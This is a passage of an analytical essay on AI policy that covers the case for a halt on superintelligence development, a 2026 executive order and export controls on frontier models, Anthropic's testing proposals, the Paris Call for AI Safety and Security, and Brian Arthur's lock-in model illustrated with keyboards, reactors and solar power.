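The table assumes that a halt works, but it might not. Rivals might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones. Suppose a halt has an even chance of collapsing, and that if it does, the world bears all the losses from halting but faces the same risks as if it had done nothing. With a catastrophe again set at 100 units, a halt would be the better choice only if the severe world were at least about 51% likely, instead of 20%.

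That problem has probably grown. The full version of the treaty relied partly on an August 2025 judgment that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to help much in creating a superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI now does a good deal of the programming at AI companies, so inspectors might also have to examine what people ask existing models to do, which is more intrusive and easier to evade. Supporters of a halt can answer that they warned this would happen if governments waited.

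Opponents also fear that whoever controls the world's supply of AI chips would gain enough power to create a lasting tyranny, especially while many democracies are weakening. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is far away, governments would gain this control over chips long before the danger it was meant to prevent could arise.

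*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A, a proposal for a slowdown negotiated between the United States and China, and compares its rules for chips to American rules for addictive medicines. Under the medicine rules, factories and buyers register with the government and accept inspections. The system aggravates doctors and patients but hasn't produced a police state. The essay admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as a ban on new open-weight models, and drop the parts that spread it. The comparison also fits Plan A better than MIRI's treaty, because the treaty would restrict what researchers may study and the medicine inspections don't.

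A halt would also forgo benefits. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that regulation has made housing too expensive and ruined American nuclear power, and they say a ban on advanced AI could exempt today's chatbots. But the world would still lose whatever more capable general models might have done for medicine and science. If those losses raised the total harm of a halt from 10 units to 20, the threshold in the original example would rise from 20% to 45%.

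The best reply may be that governments don't have to make a final choice now. They can take moderate steps that would make a halt possible later, and use the time to learn whether they need one. Even MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt its treaty all at once. In its plan, the United States and China would begin by tracking chips at home and sharing some information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares also see a role for easier laws as stepping stones.

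Only some moderate measures would make a later halt easier to enforce. A register of AI chips would help inspectors find the chips if governments decided to stop, and secure reporting channels would help them learn of secret projects. Product liability or an age limit on chatbots may be worth having for other reasons, but neither would help locate the chips. A halt also becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because training methods improve and chips spread more widely.

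## What governments have taken from each view

Governments are already making AI policy while the argument over a halt continues, and officials have to assume something about where AI is heading. An official who expects slow change can spend this year's money on protecting hospital computers and revise the rules later. One who thinks a rival will build the technology anyway will see a safety test mainly as a delay. Someone who expects extinction will think both are working on the wrong problem.

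### How a story about the future narrows the options

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one manifesto from each of three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* represented people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto represented accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics who care most about present harms, such as surveillance and racial bias. They asked four questions of each text: what the future society looks like, who wins and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of science, and how much people can still change.

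"Between Utopia and Doom" finds that each manifesto presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the writers' own remedy. For MIRI the remedy is worldwide control over AI development, for Andreessen it is free markets, and for DAIR it is a shift of power to the communities that AI harms. A reader who accepts one of these stories has little reason to consider anything else. A liability law, for example, is a distraction to someone who believes only a global off switch can prevent extinction, and an obstacle to someone who believes only free markets bring prosperity.

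Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all describe AI as inevitable and disruptive. Such claims can sustain themselves, because a government that has spent billions expecting AI to transform the economy needs that to happen and so has a reason to spend more.

Oldenburg and Papyshev overstate their case when they call all three manifestos deterministic. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics believes the outcome can still be changed. MIRI and DAIR make the same kind of conditional claim, so neither thinks its predicted outcome is inevitable. It is fair to criticize all three manifestos for accepting only a few remedies, but that is a different criticism.

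The study also can't show that any of these stories changed a policy. Three texts are a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether such ideas reach officials through lobbying, the press or some other route. They show only that some policies resemble the stories. For example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI triggered regulation at 10²⁶ FLOP of training, which fits a belief that danger grows with computing power. President Trump's order of January 2025 described AI as a contest for global leadership, which fits accelerationism.

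Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments try rules on a small scale, measure the effects and revise them, and give injured people better ways to complain and get redress. They answer the worry that this would produce endless pilot projects by citing South Korea's response to COVID-19, in which officials introduced mass testing and contact tracing quickly and corrected them as data came in. The approach is close to the gradualists' and has a similar weakness, because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island, but leave open whether the comparison holds for AI.

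### Which measures suit which view

Each view in the debate makes some policies look sensible and others pointless.

| View | Measures that suit it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradualist | Stronger cyber defenses, accident reporting, rules for each industry | Harm comes mainly from use, and society has time to adapt |
| Steering | Liability, testing before release, whistleblower protection, incentives to keep workers | Developers' incentives point the wrong way, but laws can change them |
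| Inevitability | Deregulation, subsidies | Rivals will build the technology anyway, so delay only costs the country its lead |
| Halt | Limits on computing power for training | Nobody can control a superintelligence after someone has built it |

A government can use a measure without holding the view it fits, so it is risky to infer what officials believe from the measures they choose. Accelerationists can support better cyber defenses, and someone who wants a halt can support liability in the meantime. Biden's threshold was a hundred times the level above which MIRI's treaty would ban training, and it didn't prohibit anything. None of the main measures of 2026 limits how much computing power a company may use for training, so the halt view has had the least direct effect on policy.

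### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it is a resilience program. The order gave federal agencies 30 days to start improving the defenses of government systems, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and set up a clearinghouse where the government and industry would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

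The better-known part of the order concerns new models. Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order binds only federal agencies, and under one clause, this part cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license.

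The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The order also provided no new money for the clearinghouse.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Claude Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but it also ended access for the American public. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

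In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reaches the same conclusion as the liberal Center for American Progress, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Cato adds that the government justified the export controls with verbal evidence and reported no expert evaluation.

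The evidence for this charge is two episodes within a month, which is enough to influence a company's lawyers but doesn't establish how the government will treat the next model. In some ways the arrangement is also worse than a license. An airline applying for a certificate can read the standard it has to meet and appeal a refusal, but the administration kept its framework secret after finishing it in early August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis from October, notes that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

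According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have required permits through the order alone, because that takes a law from Congress. Export controls rest on older legislation, so officials could use them at once. Kapoor and Narayanan warned about this kind of shortcut around normal lawmaking. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to grant that power openly, for limited periods, and with a right to go to court.

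The states have gone further in writing public rules. Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois to make frontier developers more open about their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Those laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### What Anthropic asked for

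In June Anthropic also proposed mandatory rules, which Amodei, its chief executive, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to airplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing would have to pass an outside test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Either a government agency or private evaluators authorized and inspected by the government could run the tests.

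His proposals for workers also fit the steering view. He suggests insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and training grants. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he would support a long-term income for people, perhaps funded by taxes on AI companies. He also wants regulators to approve new drugs faster, so he isn't simply calling for more regulation.

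Amodei expects that AI may soon resemble the material for a nuclear weapon more than an airplane, and that governments may then need much stricter rules. But he doesn't want to write those rules yet, because in 2024 nobody could have designed today's proposals well. This is in tension with his complaint that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. If Congress starts drafting only when the danger is plain, the law will probably pass too late. He wants to prepare now for a faster response, but that helps only if the preparation includes giving officials powers they can use without waiting for another statute.

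On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Going by The Next Web's account, it was weaker than the June proposals because evaluators would need no license and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. After the events of June, a company would understandably want a judge between itself and the White House. But a model that could help someone make a weapon next year might not count as an imminent risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Neither the June proposals nor the bill binds anyone unless Congress acts.

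### What moved Washington

The June order begins by praising the administration's refusal to burden AI with regulation, and then says that advanced AI creates new security concerns. Several explanations fit the details better than the idea that the middle position won the argument in Washington.

Fear of hacking explains the executive order's timing and subject. The order followed Mythos by about two months, and its test for which models it covers measures only hacking ability. If the general case for steering had persuaded the administration, the order would probably have included biological weapons or loss of control, as Amodei does. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration, with cyber threats as the main security concern.

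Lobbying helps explain why the order is weak. Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects." Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the delay followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, while the final version allowed 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

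Competition with China doesn't explain much about the government's choices by itself, since it can justify both a hands-off policy and a sudden ban. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, links the withdrawal of the earlier draft to concern that it would make American AI less competitive. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warns that the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers. But the same rivalry gives a government reason to keep a powerful hacking tool away from foreigners, even if an American company loses sales.

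Public opinion favors restraint but doesn't make clear what kind. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data found more Americans negative than positive about AI in all five surveys it compared. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could support anything from a testing law to a complete halt. The AP-NORC poll can't have prompted the order, which came four months earlier, though many people probably felt the same way in the spring. The order also does nothing about jobs or data centers, although the Center for American Progress notes that distrust of AI increasingly shows up as anger at data centers.

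The Trump administration's AI policy changed while its stated beliefs changed little, which is the best evidence that the argument about AI's future wasn't decisive. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's AI order as an obstacle to innovation. About sixteen months later, while still opposing regulation in principle, he signed an order that gave agencies some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made by intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

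The argument may have mattered earlier and less visibly. When Mythos appeared, officials needed measures they could adopt within weeks. Government scientists already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine major models before release, and people worried about AI had spent years promoting such tests. Amodei says that safety advocates deliberately supported policies that would allow a fast reaction later. The evidence, mostly timing and press reports, suggests that the government acted when it did because of a frightening model, that lobbyists limited how far it went, and that earlier advocates supplied some of the measures it used.

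### Whether the Paris Call chooses anything

Critics of the middle position suspect that "neither utopia nor doom" lets governments promise balance without choosing between competing goals. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on November 9, is a good test of that suspicion. Its signatories want AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", which nobody in the debate would object to.

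The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the first signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries, and lists nine companies, leaving out the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Paris call creates no legal duties or penalties and sets no deadlines for its promises.

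A promise amounts to a choice if it rules something out. By that standard the Call's promises vary a good deal.

| Subject | What the signatories accept | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to stop a model, even during training or internal use | When a developer has to use them |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels, without fear of retaliation | When the channels will open |
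| Safety standards | Developers will comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognize | What applies where no authority has set any |
| Outside testing | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides what is appropriate |
| Liability | Governments "recognize the need" to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage | Who will be responsible |
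| Open-weight models | Developers acknowledge both the danger of users removing safeguards and the benefits of openness | What to do when the two conflict |
| Serious incidents | Everyone will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help | Whether such a mechanism will exist |

The critics are right about open-weight models. The signatories include Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models, and Anthropic, which keeps its best models closed. All three could sign only because the text doesn't specify whether governments should restrict open models. The wording on liability has a similar defect. It is meant to give clarity both to the people AI might harm and to the companies that want legal certainty, but it doesn't specify who will pay.

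The criticism doesn't fit the promises on shutdown and whistleblowers. A developer with no way to stop a model during internal use would break the shutdown promise, which therefore applies before release, when outsiders see least. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk, so a company that never stopped a model could keep the promise just as well as one that stopped it at the first sign of trouble. The French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks enforcement power.

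The official versions of the Call differ in how firm they are. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French president's office version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), adds "verification", which would mean checking whether these promises are kept. Neither version specifies who would do the checking.

Defenders of broad language reply that it brings in signatories, who can agree on details later. Some evidence supports them. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that 58 countries agreed on a general statement in favor of open and ethical AI after an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. China was one of them, but it didn't sign the more specific Call of 2026, and neither did Google or Meta.

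But vague wording can also drive governments away. The United Kingdom refused to sign in 2025 partly because it found too little practical clarity about global governance, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* from RUSI, a British defense think tank. It signed the Call in 2026. Broad language hasn't persuaded the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, to sign either text. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" in 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions in 2026.

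A better defense is that the signatories have now put more serious concerns in writing. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts that speakers at the 2025 summit, from the opening address onward, told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Macron also used that summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Less than two years later, a declaration he sponsored lists "loss of control" among the risks that governments and companies should manage. In September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but the Paris Call cites what appears to be the same one as groundwork.

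None of this obliges a company to slow down, but it makes a later refusal harder to explain. A legislator who wants binding tests can now quote OpenAI and Microsoft on the need for independent evaluation. The companies can answer that they promised such evaluation only where appropriate, and that qualification may matter most when legislators try to turn the promise into law.

On November 23 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He can't force them to do it, but his request sets a deadline, which the Paris Call lacks. The Call's signatories could use that year to agree on which dangers would require a company to shut down a model.

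## How far the path of a technology depends on accident and choice

A deadline for agreeing on AI's dangers is useful only if AI could still turn out in more than one way and people can influence which. The middle position takes these as its first two premises. Barnett and colleagues think choices can hardly change which technologies people develop, or in what order. The history of technology has evidence for both sides, and a model from economics helps explain why.

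### How a small lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road they drive on. Once clearly more people drive on one side, everyone else has a strong reason to join them. A dog running into the road on the first morning could permanently determine which side everyone uses.

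In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Each user picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Type R users naturally prefer A and type S users naturally prefer B, but both types also gain from choosing what others have chosen.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R user | 10 + number of A users | 8 + number of B users |
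| Type S user | 8 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

Each new user is equally likely to be type R or type S. At first, type R users choose A and type S users choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival. Once A is three users ahead, that lead outweighs a type S user's natural preference for B, which is worth 2. Everyone then chooses A, and its lead can only grow. A lead of three for B has the same effect in B's favor. A lead of two isn't enough if users who value both equally stick with their natural preference.

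Before anyone has chosen, each technology has a 1/2 chance of winning. If the first user is type R, A leads by one and needs a net gain of two more users to win, while B needs a net gain of four. In a coin-tossing game like this, a player's chance of winning is proportional to the distance from defeat, so A's chance is now 4/6, or 2/3. The odds for the whole market have changed because one person arrived slightly earlier than another.

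Reversing the outcome gets more expensive as the lead grows. Once A leads by ten, a type S user gets 8 more from A than from B, so a government that wants this user to choose B must pay more than 8. If the next users are all type S, each one who takes the money shrinks the lead, so the payments can fall from just over 8 to just over 1 and then stop, for a total of a little over 36. If the government waits until A leads by twenty, the total is a little over 171. Type R users would also keep arriving, which would raise both totals. Arthur concludes that small subsidies can't revive a technology the market has excluded, while large ones may drive out the technology that was winning.

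The order in which users arrive no longer matters if one option is much better. Suppose A becomes worth 5 more to everyone. Type S users then get 13 from A and 10 from B before anybody has adopted either, so the first user picks A whatever their type, and so does every later user.

| Extra value of A to everyone | Lead A needs to lock in | Lead B needs to lock in | A's chance from an even start |
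|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 5 | None | 8 | Certain |

If A is worth 1 more to everyone, that helps it exactly as much as having one early customer. Accident therefore matters a lot when the options are nearly equal and very little when one is clearly better. But a big enough head start outweighs even a large advantage. If B already had eight users when A went on sale, everyone would choose B.

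The model applies only where benefits keep growing with adoption. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the best dam sites, so it ends up sharing the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of adoption level off. Cotton mills used two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s, because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton.

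The model also includes only what each option is worth to the person choosing it. Two reactors might cost an electricity company the same but differ greatly in how much an accident would harm the neighbors. A government can do the most good at the lowest cost when the people choosing are almost indifferent but the choice matters a lot to other people.

### Keyboards, reactors and solar panels

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the metal bars of his typewriter would jam less often. A sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of the typewriters, and the layout spread as typists learned it. Arthur calls it "manifestly inefficient" for modern typing and mentions a report that the Dvorak layout, from 1932, is 35% faster.

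The economic historian Paul David made the case of the QWERTY keyboard famous in 1985. He cited wartime experiments by the United States Navy as evidence that faster typing on the Dvorak keyboard would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged that evidence, because August Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies. They also considered the comparison with QWERTY typists unfair. They preferred a government experiment from 1956, in which ten typists needed more than 25 days of training on the Dvorak keyboard just to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than typists who got extra training on QWERTY.

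Both experiments were small, but Liebowitz and Margolis showed that nobody has proved QWERTY inferior. Many accounts ignore the dispute. The online explainer *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, for example, presents QWERTY and the VHS video recorder as plain cases of an inferior technology winning. Still, if the two keyboards are about equally good, an early lead could have decided between them. The criticism by Liebowitz and Margolis therefore undermines the claim that the market settled on the worse keyboard, without ruling out that it could have settled on the other one.

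A critique hosted by FindLaw sets a stricter standard for lock-in, requiring that people know of a better alternative, be able to switch without great expense, and remain stuck anyway. This is a sensible test of market failure, because staying put is the right decision when switching costs more than it gains. But the middle position doesn't need markets to fail in this sense, because people have more reason to think carefully before taking a path if leaving it will be expensive.

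It is hard to tell whether a losing technology was worse or only less developed. With the numbers above, once A has 100 users and B has none, a type S user gets 108 from A and 10 from B. B looks much worse, although the same user would prefer it if both were equally widespread. Arthur thinks this may have happened to the steam car. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two gasoline models were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day, and larger manufacturers then switched to gasoline. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. But nobody had spent seventy years improving the steam engine for cars, so we can't tell from this estimate which would have won.

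Nuclear power is a more serious case because of its effects on other people. Most reactors are cooled with ordinary water, known as light water. Cowan (1990) writes that light water is considered inferior to other designs and became dominant largely because the Navy had invested heavily in developing it early on for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was too far ahead. This corresponds to the last row of the table, in which a head start of eight users beats a better product. The judgment that the other designs were better has the same weakness as the steam estimate, since few people built them. The Navy chose light water deliberately, for its own purposes, and power companies inherited that choice, so light water's lead wasn't a matter of luck. Canada and Britain backed different designs and ran them for decades, so a determined government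 could still choose an alternative.

Solar power, Drago's template for AI that assists workers, is the best evidence that people can change an established path on purpose. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity, and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand for panels. The cost of electricity from large solar farms then fell by more than four fifths during the 2010s. This looks like the rescue in the model, where payments start high and shrink as the new technology improves.

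It is unclear how much of the fall in solar prices the subsidies caused. Satellite makers and others who needed power far from any grid were already buying solar cells, and the computer chip industry was making silicon cheaper anyway. Without subsidies, solar would probably still have become competitive, but years or decades later, after people had burned much more coal. Steering a technology can also be expensive. Several governments subsidized solar for many years, and the subsidies worked only because the panels could still be improved so much.

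### What separate inventors and societies have in common

If several people invent the same thing independently, no single inventor's choice decided whether it would exist. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) gives the example of the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented in the 1930s. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 such cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton noted that scholars had repeatedly discovered the pattern itself.

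These lists leave out inventions that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy collected attempts to measure how often people make the same discovery independently. He tentatively puts the rate of simultaneous discovery in science at 2% to 3%, and the chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within a decade at perhaps 8%. If that chance stayed the same each decade, about a third of inventions would reappear within fifty years. He also finds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas people recognize as important and much rarer for the rest.

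The low figures probably understate how replaceable inventors are. Once an invention is public, other people can read about it and have no reason to work it out again, so the rate of independent invention would be higher if the first inventor had never lived. Big inventions matter most to the argument about AI, and they are the most likely to have several independent inventors.

A technology can also be invented repeatedly without being widely used. On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly gives the example of the picture phone, which people kept inventing for decades although hardly anybody used it. An artist imagined it in 1878, two years after the telephone patent, and the German post office demonstrated working models in 1938. Companies later installed it in New York phone booths.

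Societies that developed in isolation offer another test. In a passage that Drago quotes and disputes, Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish, whose ancestors had lived apart for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids, money, the concept of zero, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. These similarities are hard to explain unless some solutions work much better than others.

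Drago's counterexample is the wheel. According to *Trade and Technology*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, the peoples of Mesoamerica and the Andes had no wheeled transport before 1492. But Mesoamericans made wheeled toys, so they knew the principle, and the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that these peoples had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago answers that they could have pushed carts by hand and that the Incas had llamas. He may be right, but a handcart improves on carrying a load much less than an ox cart does. If the wheel was less useful in the Americas, its absence there is weak evidence that societies with the same options make different choices.

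The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected better cases in a series of essays on technological contingency. In *Technically Lost*, he notes that people in the medieval Middle East gave up wheels and ox carts, which were absent from the 5th century until the 19th. They had used carts before, so ignorance can't be the reason. Historians often explain the change by the pack camel, which needed no road. People in the region also used a sophisticated form of block printing from the 9th to the 14th century, but it was then forgotten so completely that scholars learned only recently that it had existed. Cahokia, a large and hierarchical society in North America, had no writing.

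Many people dismiss such cases because they come from before the Industrial Revolution. They might say that a true technological civilization would have converged with the others. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, replies that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because any society that took a different path no longer counts. He goes through five tests that people might use to exclude a society and finds problems with all of them:

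- Famous monuments and armies are a circular test. If people call a society civilized because it built certain things, it is no surprise that all civilizations built them.
- Lasting art favors whoever worked in stone. In the 2nd century the Kushans, in what is now Pakistan, put up wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, which lightning later burned to the ground.
- Treating people well would exclude many oppressive empires whose technology historians obviously need to study.
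- Surviving shocks doesn't separate advanced societies from the rest, because invaders with simpler technology sometimes defeated them.
- Contributing to the Industrial Revolution is the most plausible test, but historians disagree about what caused it. If it was cheap coal, few earlier inventions mattered. If it was the spread of ideas, the printing press mattered most.

Maas accepts that recent societies teach us more about our own. He asks only that people admit the older cases as evidence before deciding how much weight to give them. That seems right, but the older cases are better evidence of what can work than of what can survive competition. Cahokia did not have to keep up with a literate rival, while an AI company may have a competitor only months behind. Dafoe likewise thinks competition limits choice mainly over the long run.

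Maas's research on lost technologies gives the other side some support, because useful ideas do seem to come back. He lists dozens of forgotten technologies, but people later recovered nearly all of them or found equivalents. The only one he names as truly lost and arguably never equaled is the Electronium, an early machine for composing electronic music.

Even when a technology seems inevitable in hindsight, the wait for it can be long and deadly. A cure for scurvy was known by 1747 and was standard in the British navy by 1799. But in 1860 the navy replaced this cure, lemon juice, with a substitute that didn't work, and doctors did not rediscover the real remedy until the early 1900s.

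Hindsight also makes the past look more orderly than it was. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* quotes the historian Thomas Misa, who says we usually see only the technologies that won. We have few records of the alternatives or of how people rejected them, so we wrongly assume technology could not have developed differently.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy expects that policy can strongly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will tend to appear eventually. Most of this evidence fits that conclusion. The details can be important, such as which kind of nuclear reactor gets built. Policy has room to act because the number of possible technologies is enormous. Even the forty or so keys of a typewriter can be arranged in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. People explore a small fraction of the possibilities, somewhat haphazardly, and whatever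 gets an early lead tends to keep it. But the useful fraction may be small, and inventors can discover the same laws of nature by many routes, so the major technologies are still likely to appear.

### Which parts of AI's path look open

By that standard, some form of capable AI looks forced. Once cheap computing and huge amounts of digital text existed, many groups had the means and the motive to train language models. Adding computing power has kept improving the models, and customers pay for systems that finish a task alone. The leading companies have all ended up with similar products, but this is weaker evidence that the outcome was forced than the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish, because the companies read each other's research and hire each other's staff.

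The timing was less fixed. Drago points out that Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation, and most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer, but he doesn't show that. Computing was getting cheaper regardless, so they may have brought it only a few years closer, though a few years can matter a great deal, as with scurvy.

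Chips and methods look contingent too, at least in the short run. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the chips already available. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which ordinary processors did slowly and graphics chips, developed for video games, did fast. Maas comments that this wasn't a permanent lock-in, since neural networks eventually got suitable hardware.

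The same thing could now be happening to other AI methods. Today's chips, software and researchers' skills all suit one approach, which Issues in Science and Technology's *History Can Help Us Chart AI’s Future* describes as finding patterns in past examples without any knowledge of the thing being modeled. The article traces some of AI's bias and misinformation to this approach. A method that was easier to inspect might be much safer, but it would start with almost none of the money and tools that the current one has. Like the steam car, it would perform poorly at first, whether or not it could eventually become as good. Governments could find out only by funding one or two alternatives generously for years, and most such projects would probably fail.

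Whether to release models openly is a choice, since companies with similar technology have chosen differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) treats proprietary and open-weight models as separate paths and looks for small decisions that had large effects later. But the leading company can charge for access, while one that is behind may gain more by giving its model away to attract users. There will often be a company that is behind, so one developer's decision to stay closed may change little. Opening a model is harder to undo, because nobody can recall the copies users have downloaded. A government that isn't sure how dangerous open models will be therefore has a reason to wait before allowing the most capable ones, although waiting also does harm if open models help people defend themselves.

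Unlike AI, the technologies in Arthur's model have no owners who can cut prices to win early users. An AI company can sell its product at a loss for years until customers have built their businesses around it, so its lead may come from deliberate strategy and money rather than luck. Competition authorities can sometimes act against such a strategy, but they can't regulate the chance order in which customers arrive.

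AI may also affect how easily people can leave a path. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new forms of path dependence as AI takes over writing software, because whoever controls the tools and computing behind that work gains strategic power. But AI also makes some changes easier. Much of the cost of switching to a different chip or supplier comes from rewriting old programs, which AI agents can now do cheaply. A company could therefore find it easier to replace its other technology, but not the AI that rewrites its programs.

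How the public will respond is another open question. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI without organizing to resist. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's description of technology as an open door that people decide whether to walk through, whereas Dafoe thinks competition pushes them through. Resistance makes AI's future harder to predict, but not necessarily better. A frightened public could demand careful testing or support whichever leader promises to win the race.

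### Whether assistance is a near equal of replacement

For workers, the most important question is whether AI that assists people can compete with AI that replaces them. If the two are about equally good for employers, taxes and early habits could decide which one spreads. If replacement is far better for employers, a government would have to spend more and more to prevent it.

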